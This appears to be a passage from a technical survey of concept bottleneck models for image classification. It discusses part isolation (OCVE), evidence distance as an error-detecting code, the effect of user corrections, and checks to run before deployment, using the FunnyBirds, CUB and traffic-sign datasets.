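OCVE runs a network once per part, which takes up to 2.4 times the computation of the joint CBM. A design that needs less computation runs one network over the whole image and averages its features inside each part's mask. With the same kind of detector and labels as OCVE, this mask-pooled model certified 37% of the new birds, and 13.8% of its certificates were wrong. Larger networks reduced that error rate to between 4.6% and 6.6%, while OCVE's stayed near 0.5%.

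The network mixes information from different parts of the image before the mask is applied to the features. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in pretrained vision transformers. They trained linear classifiers to predict the attributes of every body part from the features of a single part. They then compared how well the right part and the wrong parts predicted each attribute, using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1. They call the difference part specificity.

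With DINOv3 on CUB photographs, masking the features gave a part specificity of 0.019, while keeping the parts separate from the network's first layer onwards gave 0.070. In the first case, a wing's features predicted the head's attributes almost as well as the head's own features did. On CelebA's faces, the two figures were 0.036 and 0.266. Keeping the parts separate from the first layer raised part specificity on CUB by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7, depending on the network.

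Specificity on CUB was low even with complete separation, because the colour of a bird's head helps to predict the colour of its wing. A low value alone therefore doesn't prove that the features are mixed, but the difference between early and late masking does. Aniraj and colleagues did not test unseen combinations, but their results may explain the gap between OCVE and mask pooling. The results apply to any concept model that selects a region only after a network has processed the whole image.

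### Signs with a shape and a symbol

Traffic signs don't divide into parts as neatly as FunnyBirds do. Ngo and colleagues used two readers. One identified the shape, border colour and background colour from an image of the sign with its middle painted over. The other identified the pictogram and any text from a greyscale crop of the middle. During training, the researchers also inverted light and dark at random in these crops, which makes the sign's colours harder to infer.

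This lowered certified risk on new combinations from the joint CBM's 99.8% to 67%. When the second reader used colour and no inversion, the risk was 81%.

The square crop still included the slanted edges of triangular signs, which gave the pictogram reader a clue to the frame. When it misread upright triangles, 94% of its wrong answers were pictograms that had appeared with that frame in training, compared with 16% for circular signs, whose borders lay outside the crop. The researchers therefore replaced the square with a disc that fits inside the border of every sign, and risk fell to 47%, or 44% with a vision transformer.

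For every 100 new signs, the joint CBM issued 42 wrong certificates and almost no right ones. The two readers issued about 22 wrong and 11 right. Adding the disc roughly doubled the right certificates, to 22, but only reduced the wrong ones to 19.

Most of the remaining errors are in the pictogram. Many involve rare symbols that differ in small details, such as left and right chevrons or kinds of winding road. Cropping out the frame removes a misleading cue but doesn't add examples of rare symbols. With the disc and the vision transformer, just three sign types accounted for 39–51% of the wrong certificates in each split.

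### Real birds

CUB needed a different kind of certificate because its table gives the percentage of annotators' judgements that found an attribute in a species, so no row simply matches or fails to match the predicted attributes. Ngo and colleagues divided the bird into head, wing, body, tail and legs. One network located these regions, others judged whether each was visible, and a separate reader predicted the attributes of each region from its own crop. The model issued a certificate if at least two regions were visible and leaving out any one of them did not change the predicted species. This rule tests whether the prediction is stable, which is weaker than ruling out every other species.

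When the only possible answers were the 50 species left out of training, these isolated readers identified 63.1% of the birds, compared with 55.3% for the prototype model and 47.9% for the joint reader. The isolated readers certified 43% of the photographs, and 17.7% of those certificates were wrong. At the same coverage, the prototype model was wrong on 24.0% and the joint reader on 34.3%.

The size of the lead over the prototype model is uncertain. Its 95% interval ran from −0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. A larger comparison, with six splits and three training runs of each model, gave a lead of 6.3 points, with an interval of 1.1 to 11.5. The prototype model is also a simplified version of the published one. Trained under the original conditions, it reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for the published model, so a full version might eliminate the lead.

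The comparison with pooled features is more reliable. With the same keypoints, boxes and certificate rule, the risk was 28.9% for pooling and 17.5% for separate crops. The crops kept their advantage when one network read all five of them, and also when the researchers reduced the image to the pooling model's resolution.

These figures all depend on limiting the model's options to new species. With all 200 species as options, 74% of the isolated readers' certificates for new species were wrong, because their scores favoured familiar species. Subtracting a constant from the familiar species' scores reduced this to 24%, but the researchers tuned the constant on the test images. When both models received the same correction, the isolated readers' risk across familiar and new species was 25.5%, no better than the prototype model's 24.8%.

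### Shortcuts inside a single crop

Separate crops don't help with concepts that share a region. The 112 attributes of the head share one, for example, and the isolated readers missed most of SUB's changes there.

Ngo and colleagues divided the head further, with separate readers for the bill, the crown and forehead, the eye, the throat and the nape. The readers then followed 42% of the head changes, up from 33%, while their preference for the wrong value on real photographs stayed at 6%. The share followed rose from 49% to 63% for throat changes but stayed very low for changes of eye colour, at 1.7%. On ordinary photographs of new species, certified risk fell from 18.6% to 14.9%. Five readers have more capacity than one, so the gain may not come only from removing shortcuts. The approach is also limited because no crop can separate the colour of a wing from its pattern.

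### What isolation costs

On familiar test images, OCVE was less accurate than the four whole-image designs, getting 60.5% right compared with their 70–73%. Missing parts explain little of this gap, since on complete familiar birds OCVE still got only 82% right, compared with 93% for the joint CBM. Perfect part readings would give about 96%. OCVE's detector and readers make more mistakes or abstain more often. For every 100 complete familiar birds, OCVE issued 70 certificates, nearly all right, while the joint CBM issued 97, of which about 6 were wrong. A user who never meets a new combination might reasonably prefer the joint CBM.

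OCVE also needs someone to mark parts for training. FunnyBirds and CUB already come with marked parts, but not every dataset does.

An experiment with blurred, noisy and low-contrast images shows how much can depend on those masks. Ngo and colleagues trained OCVE and a standard network on all fifty FunnyBirds classes and compared their errors at equal coverage. They counted only the OCVE certificates in which at least two readings ruled out each of the other classes.

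| Source of the part masks | OCVE's risk | Standard network's risk |
|---|---|---|
| The program that drew the birds | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| A part detector | 19.7% | 2.3% |
| A part detector, after retraining both models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

With true masks, OCVE looked far more robust than the standard network, but those masks gave the exact position of every part however badly the image was degraded, and no real application has them. With predicted masks, OCVE was less robust than the standard network. (The standard network is the same in the first two rows, but its risk changes because OCVE's coverage does.) After the researchers trained OCVE's readers on predicted masks and both models on degraded images, the two were practically equal in robustness, and OCVE was six percentage points less accurate on clean images. OCVE's benefit in FunnyBirds is therefore specific to new combinations.

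Giving true masks to readers trained on predicted masks even raised certified risk on new classes, from 0.5% to 4.9%. The readers had adapted to the detector's slightly different outlines and misread small parts when given the true ones.

### Separate first layers

Attribute Invariant Networks separate concepts without cropping anything. Camposampiero and colleagues compute the prediction for attribute *i* as

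*f*ᵢ(*x*) = *g*ᵢ(*m*(*h*ᵢ(*x*))),

where *h*ᵢ is a first layer that belongs to that attribute alone, *m* is a large network that all attributes share, and *g*ᵢ is the attribute's own output layer. The shared network processes each attribute's features in a separate pass. During training, an error on colour therefore changes the colour layer and the shared network, but never the first layer for shape.

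This is the only one of the alternatives here whose inventors tested it directly on unseen combinations. Accuracy rose by an average of 23.43 percentage points over a standard ResNet-18 on six datasets, and the model needed only 6.4–16% more parameters. A fully separate network for each attribute needs 300–600% more. Four of the datasets show how much the gain varies:

| Dataset | Standard ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | Fully separate networks |
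|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |

Sharing the network reduces the number of parameters but not the computation, because the network still runs once for every attribute. The usual CUB concepts would require 112 passes.

Each first layer still receives the whole image, so the wing's layer can learn to detect the beak that usually comes with the wing. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not guarantee independence between attributes. Their training sets also covered far more of the possible combinations than forty FunnyBirds classes do, which made their test much easier. On FunnyBirds, even fully separate whole-image networks had a much higher certified risk than OCVE. An Attribute Invariant Network shares more between attributes than those networks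 do, so it would probably not do better.

### Attention to named parts

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) assigns most concepts to a body part inside the network. A frozen DINOv3 network divides the image into 1,024 patches and computes features for each. Twelve attention units, one for each part, compute weighted averages of these features. Each of 293 CUB attributes depends only on the average for its own part, while 19 attributes of size and shape use an average for the whole bird.

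The throat-colour score therefore cannot use the average for the beak. But the "throat" average describes the throat only if the attention falls there and the features in that place are about the throat. Ramachandram measured the first condition by checking whether the most heavily weighted patch lay within one patch of the labelled part:

| Training images with marked parts | Attention on the right part | Species accuracy |
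|---|---|---|
| All | 70.4% | 88.9% |
| About 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| None | 8.0% | 86.4% |

Ramachandram concludes that grounding requires little annotation, since a few dozen marked images provide most of it with no loss of accuracy. In the last row, attention was almost always in the wrong place, yet the model lost only 2.5 percentage points of species accuracy, and its ability to rank images by concept hardly changed. The features in those wrong places must have contained nearly as much useful information as those in the right ones, which is what Aniraj and colleagues found in the same family of networks.

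Locating the right part of the image does not stop leakage either. When Ramachandram prevented the species labels from influencing the concept scores, species accuracy dropped from 89.0% to 77.1%.

The model was tested only on ordinary photographs of the 200 familiar species. Ngo and colleagues used mask pooling as a simple stand-in for designs of this kind, and its 13.8% risk is the nearest evidence about unseen combinations.

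*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* also doesn't test its evidence-aligned CBM on unseen combinations. The model's localization scores were 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points above the best of twelve other concept models on six datasets. But those scores fell by at most 3.9 points when the researchers froze the whole pretrained network and trained only the layers above it. Most of the improvement in localization therefore doesn't require changing the pretrained features.

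### Concepts with pictures attached

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that users can't tell from a concept's name what the model uses it to represent. Its model cuts the image into parts and hides everything outside each part before reading it, as OCVE does. It then matches each part to the most similar learned prototype. Each prototype has a picture and a list of concepts, and the model assigns those concepts to the part. A user can look through all the prototypes and correct any whose list doesn't match its picture. In a test on handwritten digits with deliberately wrong labels, such corrections raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

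The model was about as accurate as an ordinary CBM on CUB, predicting 90.0% of concepts and 63.4% of species correctly. However, Colamonaco and colleagues treated each CUB photograph as a single part, so the model did not read the wing and the beak from separate parts of the image.

They did not test unseen combinations, and the design may not work well on them. Each prototype has a complete list of concepts for its part. If the part is a whole bird, an image with a new combination will usually get the list of the most similar familiar bird, which is the failure seen on SUB. With smaller parts, the same problem would apply only to new combinations within a part, such as a shape and colour not previously seen together. A user could add a prototype for the missing combination, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

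The links between concepts also affect corrections. When a user corrects one concept, the model can discard every prototype that conflicts with the correction and update the other concepts to match the remaining prototypes. This made corrections more effective on ordinary CUB photographs, because one correction fixed several errors. On a bird with an unusual combination of parts, however, correcting the beak could change a correct reading of the wing to the type that normally goes with that beak.

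## How can a user tell whether a concept explanation holds after the data have changed?

A user who receives a certificate for an unfamiliar bird has the picture, the model's readings of its parts and the concept-to-class table, but no correct answer to compare them with. The user can still use the table to check how many readings would have to be wrong for the certificate to be wrong.

### The table as an error-detecting code

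Engineers who send data over a noisy line choose the permitted messages so that any two differ in several symbols. If noise changes one symbol, the result is no longer a permitted message, and the receiver can detect the error. Ngo and colleagues apply this idea to a concept-to-class table, treating each row as a permitted message and a misread part as a changed symbol. However, the rows describe bird species and were not designed for error detection, so any two are not guaranteed to differ in several parts.

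Suppose a certificate names class ŷ. For each rival class *y*′, let *R*(*y*′) be the set of readings that don't fit it. The evidence distance is the smallest number of readings that exclude any rival:

*d*(*x*) = min |*R*(*y*′)|, taken over all *y*′ ≠ ŷ.

To see how it works, take the three toy species from earlier and give them tails:

| Species | Beak | Wing | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | striped | long |
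| B | yellow | plain | long |
| C | red | plain | short |

A picture shows a species C bird, and the model misreads its wing as striped.

- **If the tail is out of view,** the readings are "red beak, striped wing". They fit only species A, so the model certifies A. Only the wing reading excludes C, which makes the distance 1, and one misreading was enough to produce a wrong certificate.
- **If the tail is visible,** the readings are "red beak, striped wing, short tail". They fit no species, so the model abstains. To certify A it would also have to misread the tail as long. That certificate would have distance 2, since the beak and wing exclude B, and the wing and tail exclude C.

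In general, a wrong certificate at distance *d* contains at least *d* misreadings, because the true class is one of the excluded rivals and every reading that excludes it must be wrong. This holds even if the errors are not independent, but only if the table is correct and includes the true class. Suppose a fourth species, missing from the table, has a red beak, a striped wing and a short tail. A bird of that species would get a certificate for A whenever its tail was hidden, even if every reading was correct.

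### Short explanations are fragile

The shortest sufficient explanation, though naturally appealing, may rest on a single concept. For species A, "striped wing" is enough, because no other species has one. If the striped wing is a misreading, nothing else in the explanation counts against species C.

Every shortest explanation has this weakness. None of its readings can be dropped, so each one must be the only reading that excludes some rival, and a mistake in it can make that rival fit. To tolerate *k* misreadings, an explanation needs at least *k* + 1 readings that exclude each rival. For species A, tolerating one misreading takes all three parts. Ngo and colleagues conclude that explanations built on perception should favour this tolerance over brevity.

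A short explanation is still useful to someone who can check it against the picture. If the user can see that the wing is striped, and the table is correct and complete, the bird is species A, even if the model misread its beak and tail. OCVE, which reads each part from its own crop, reports the evidence distance and the readings that exclude the nearest rival, so the user knows where to look first. To confirm the answer, the user has to check enough readings to exclude every rival.

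### What the distance predicted

Suppose a model makes *m* readings, each wrong with probability at most *ε*, and the errors are independent. The probability that an image gets a wrong certificate with distance *d* or more is then at most

C(*m*, *d*) *ε*ᵈ,

where C(*m*, *d*) is the number of ways to choose *d* of the *m* readings. With five readings and a 1% error rate, this is 5% for distance 1 and 0.1% for distance 2. These are shares of all images. If only a fifth of images received a certificate at distance 2, up to 0.5% of those certificates could be wrong.

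OCVE's results on FunnyBirds are consistent with this. With familiar and new classes pooled, 22 of its 3,529 certificates at distance 1 were wrong, and none of the 1,195 at distance 2 or more were. If distance made no difference, all 22 errors would fall at distance 1 by chance about once in 600 times.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because images with a larger distance also tend to show more parts. Sixteen of the 22 errors came from certificates with only two or three readings, which rarely reach distance 2. When Ngo and colleagues compared certificates with the same number of readings, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). OCVE made so few mistakes that independent errors would have produced only about 0.4 wrong certificates at distance 2 or more, so finding none is very weak support for the formula.

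On traffic signs, the distance was misleading. OCVE issued about 8,300 certificates for signs with new combinations of properties, and the 29 with distance 2 were all wrong.

Much of this comes from the table, in which nearly every held-out sign had a neighbour that differed from it in one property, so a correct certificate for a held-out sign could almost never exceed distance 1. A certificate at distance 2 was possible only for the 26 of 244 combinations that had no such neighbour, and these were almost never the right answer for a new sign. On familiar signs, certificates at larger distances were more reliable. Only 2 of 1,401 were wrong at distance 2 or more, compared with 105 of 8,265 at distance 1. A user who doesn't know whether a sign is new therefore can't tell whether to trust a certificate at distance 2.

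The other part of the explanation is that the errors occurred together. In 16 of the 29 cases, a single network misread both the pictogram and the text, which it reads from the same crop. If two readings each fail on 1% of images, both fail on one image in 10,000 when the failures are independent, but on one in 100 when they always occur together, in which case the second reading adds no protection.

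Counting networks instead of properties did not solve the problem. Fourteen certificates had readings from both of OCVE's networks against every rival, and all fourteen were wrong. Separate networks can still fail on the same image, for instance because it is unusual for both, and the table made a correct certificate impossible at that distance anyway. A joint CBM is more vulnerable because all its readings come from one network, which can infer several parts from the same cue.

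### Confidence, agreement and a faulty table

Most classifiers report a confidence, so users might reasonably accept only the most confident answers. Ngo and colleagues tested this on the new FunnyBirds classes. They kept each model's most confident predictions for 52% of the images, the same share that OCVE certified. They also tried a stricter cutoff of 25%. OCVE ranks its certificates by evidence distance.

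| Model | Wrong among its top 52% | Wrong among its top 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 93.2% | 98.7% |
| CEM | 91.7% | 97.8% |
| Prototype model | 31.5% | 18.3% |
| Mask-pooled model | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| OCVE | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Being more selective helped with the last three models but made results worse with the first two. A likely reason for the worse results is that a joint CBM is most confident when its readings all fit a familiar bird, and for a new bird those readings are wrong. Even OCVE's confidence was a poor guide on traffic signs, where 47% of the most confident 5% of its certificates for new signs were wrong.

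A user could also count the readings that agree with the answer, but two are too few. Ngo and colleagues took OCVE's own part readings, which are nearly perfect, and accepted the best-scoring class whenever at least two readings agreed with it. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.5% to 15.4%, although the rule also produced answers for more images (79%). More than half of the answers were wrong when exactly two readings agreed, compared with at most 1.5% when four did.

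The rule fails because evidence can agree with one class without ruling out the others. A red beak, for example, agrees equally well with species A and species C. Even when the rule was limited to the answers with the most agreement, so that it answered as many images as OCVE, 3.7% were wrong.

All of this assumes a correct table. To find out how much that matters, Ngo and colleagues replaced some of its entries with wrong variants and left OCVE's readings alone:

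| Wrong entries in the table | Certified risk on new classes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 11.2% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 30% | 38% |

Each row has five entries, so if 10% of entries are wrong, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the rows are fully correct. A faulty row often leads the model to abstain because the readings match no row, but sometimes they match a different faulty row. The higher error rates are plausible, since the first draft of the traffic-sign table needed changes to 36% of its entries.

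A model can also return a short list of candidates when the readings fit more than one class. This worked well on FunnyBirds, where allowing lists of up to three classes raised OCVE's coverage from 52% to 70%, and only 0.6% of the lists missed the true class. On new traffic signs, however, lists of up to five missed the true sign 64% of the time, because one misread pictogram is usually enough to remove it from the list.

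### Covering the part that decides

If a certificate depends on the wing, users can also test the model directly by covering the wing in the picture and resubmitting it. If the model does require a visible wing, it should then abstain.

Ngo and colleagues covered a decisive part of the bird in images of new FunnyBirds classes, using an average of 782 images per split. OCVE issued a certificate for only 2.3% of these images. The joint CBM still certified a single class for 60% of them, compared with 51% when the new birds were complete, so hiding the decisive part doesn't seem to have made it certify less often.

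When the joint CBM needed high confidence instead of a certificate, the share of images it answered on fell to 31%. The prototype model, also judged by confidence, answered on 15.5% of the images, and the mask-pooled model on 17%.

The result cannot be read directly as an error rate. The OCVE variant that received each part at its original size had a certified risk of about 1%, but it answered 6% of the covered images with the smallest window and 15% with the largest. A model can also pass by rarely answering. One version of the prototype model, built on a frozen CLIP encoder, answered only 0.5% of the covered images, but it recognized just 31% of familiar birds.

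Even when the visible parts of a bird agree on a species, a hidden part could favour another. Ngo and colleagues covered the head in photographs of real birds from CUB, where a certificate only has to hold when any one visible region is left out. The model reported the head as hidden in 82% of these images, but even then, 41% of the certificates it issued were wrong. In one case, the visible regions agreed with one another and the model certified a black-footed albatross as a rusty blackbird.

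A stricter rule fills in the hidden region with whatever would most favor each rival and certifies only if no rival wins. When the head was covered, this rule abstained on 98% of the images. It certified 40% of ordinary photographs, slightly fewer than the 43% certified by the original rule.

### When correcting a concept doesn't help

A user who finds a misread concept can correct it, but the correction may not have the intended effect. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues studied this by degrading images and then replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones. In the main experiment, they added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels very dark or very bright, to images of birds, animals, faces and everyday objects. They chose which concepts to correct at random, in groups of related concepts where possible.

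In a strict CBM, correcting a concept sets its score to a fixed value such as 1. Once the user has corrected every concept, nothing from the noisy image reaches the label predictor, and accuracy is the same as for a clean image. In a CEM, setting the probability to 1 selects the concept's "present" vector, but the network computed that vector from the noisy image, so it can still mislead the label predictor even after the user has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

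With only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts, a CEM identified 74% of the birds in clean photographs but 24% after noise altered 5% of the pixels. To judge the user's corrections, the researchers trained a separate classifier that received only the corrected concepts. Most models that used image information beyond the concepts often did worse than this classifier, so the corrections would have been more useful without that information.

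Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a part computed from the image:

**c**ᵢ⁺ = **c̄**ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *H*(p̂ᵢ)) **r**ᵢ⁺(*x*).

Here *H* is the entropy of the predicted probability, which measures the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. The image part disappears at a probability of 0.5, where the entropy is 1, and 92% of it remains at 0.99, where the entropy is about 0.08. On noisy animal pictures with only nine concepts, corrections to MixCEM gave up to about 48% better accuracy than corrections to a CEM. Corrections to MixCEM also worked better after a change of background. When the concept list was incomplete and the user corrected every concept, MixCEM was more than ten percentage points more accurate than IntCEM, a CEM variant trained specifically for corrections.

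MixCEM relies on the model becoming less certain when the data change. Noise did make it less certain, but new combinations of concepts may not. The joint CBM on FunnyBirds was most confident about new birds that it got wrong. If MixCEM behaved the same way, it would keep nearly all the image information when that information was most misleading. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested noise, blur, lower resolution, geometric distortion, new backgrounds and a switch from handwritten to photographed digits, but not new combinations.

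Corrections are more predictable when the class is looked up in a table of each species' concepts. Suppose the model reads a species C bird as "red beak, striped wing, long tail" and classifies it as species A. The user corrects the wing to "plain". The concepts now match no species in the table, so the user knows something else is wrong. Once the user corrects the tail, the answer becomes C. A label predictor that has learned only familiar species would give an answer even when the concepts match no species, and it could never answer C, because C is not one of the species it learned.

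### Checks before deployment

Developers have more options than users, because they have correct answers and can retrain the model. Most of the experiments described so far can serve as checks:

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Leave some combinations out of training, then count wrong certificates with all classes as options | How often the model fails on new combinations of this kind | How it handles combinations further from the training data |
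| Replace one feature of a known bird | Whether the model follows the change | Whether a failure comes from the feature or from the image generator, unless there is a control |
| Cover the decisive part | Whether the model answers without the evidence it needs | Whether it reads the part correctly when the part is visible |
| Blur a concept's own part, then an unrelated part | Whether the score depends more on the right part | Why a score stays the same |
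| Predict the label from the concept scores alone | Whether the model also uses information outside the scores | Whether the scores have the right visual basis |
| Correct concepts on degraded images | Whether corrections still improve the answer | Whether real users will notice the errors |
| Compare the table with photographs | Which entries are wrong | Which classes are missing |

Several of these checks come from Saralajew and colleagues, who tested whether a concept score depends on the evidence a person would look at before correcting it. This is a precondition for corrections, which they did not test themselves. Comparing the model with a classifier trained on the true image-level concept labels, as they did, is also an easy way to spot a possible problem. If the model is far more accurate, as on CUB, the gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a fault.

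Even a well-regarded architecture needs testing. Sinha and Zhang compared ten published concept models on six properties, including robustness to small changes in the input and a good response to corrections, and found that none had all six. Their survey also describes attacks that add or remove a concept without changing the predicted label, so a developer who monitors only the labels could miss a corrupted explanation.

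The most direct check is to leave some combinations of concepts out of training and then test the explanations on them, because this measures the failure itself. Ordinary testing is a poor substitute, since OCVE was wrong in about 1% of its certificates for familiar traffic signs but 67% of those for new ones. The test should use the same part detector as the finished product, because true part masks made OCVE look far more robust to degraded images than it was. It should also cover more than one training run. When Ngo and colleagues retrained their CUB model with the same code, data and random seeds, the share of wrong certificates changed by up to 4.2 percentage points.

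A user also needs enough test images. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent certificates, its true error rate could still be about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes roughly 300 certificates without an error. But photographs of the same class are not independent, and an average can hide classes on which the model nearly always fails. The best version of OCVE for traffic signs was wrong in 44% of its certificates for new signs, but in each split, 16 to 22 of the 48 or 49 new combinations that received certificates had error rates of at least 90%.
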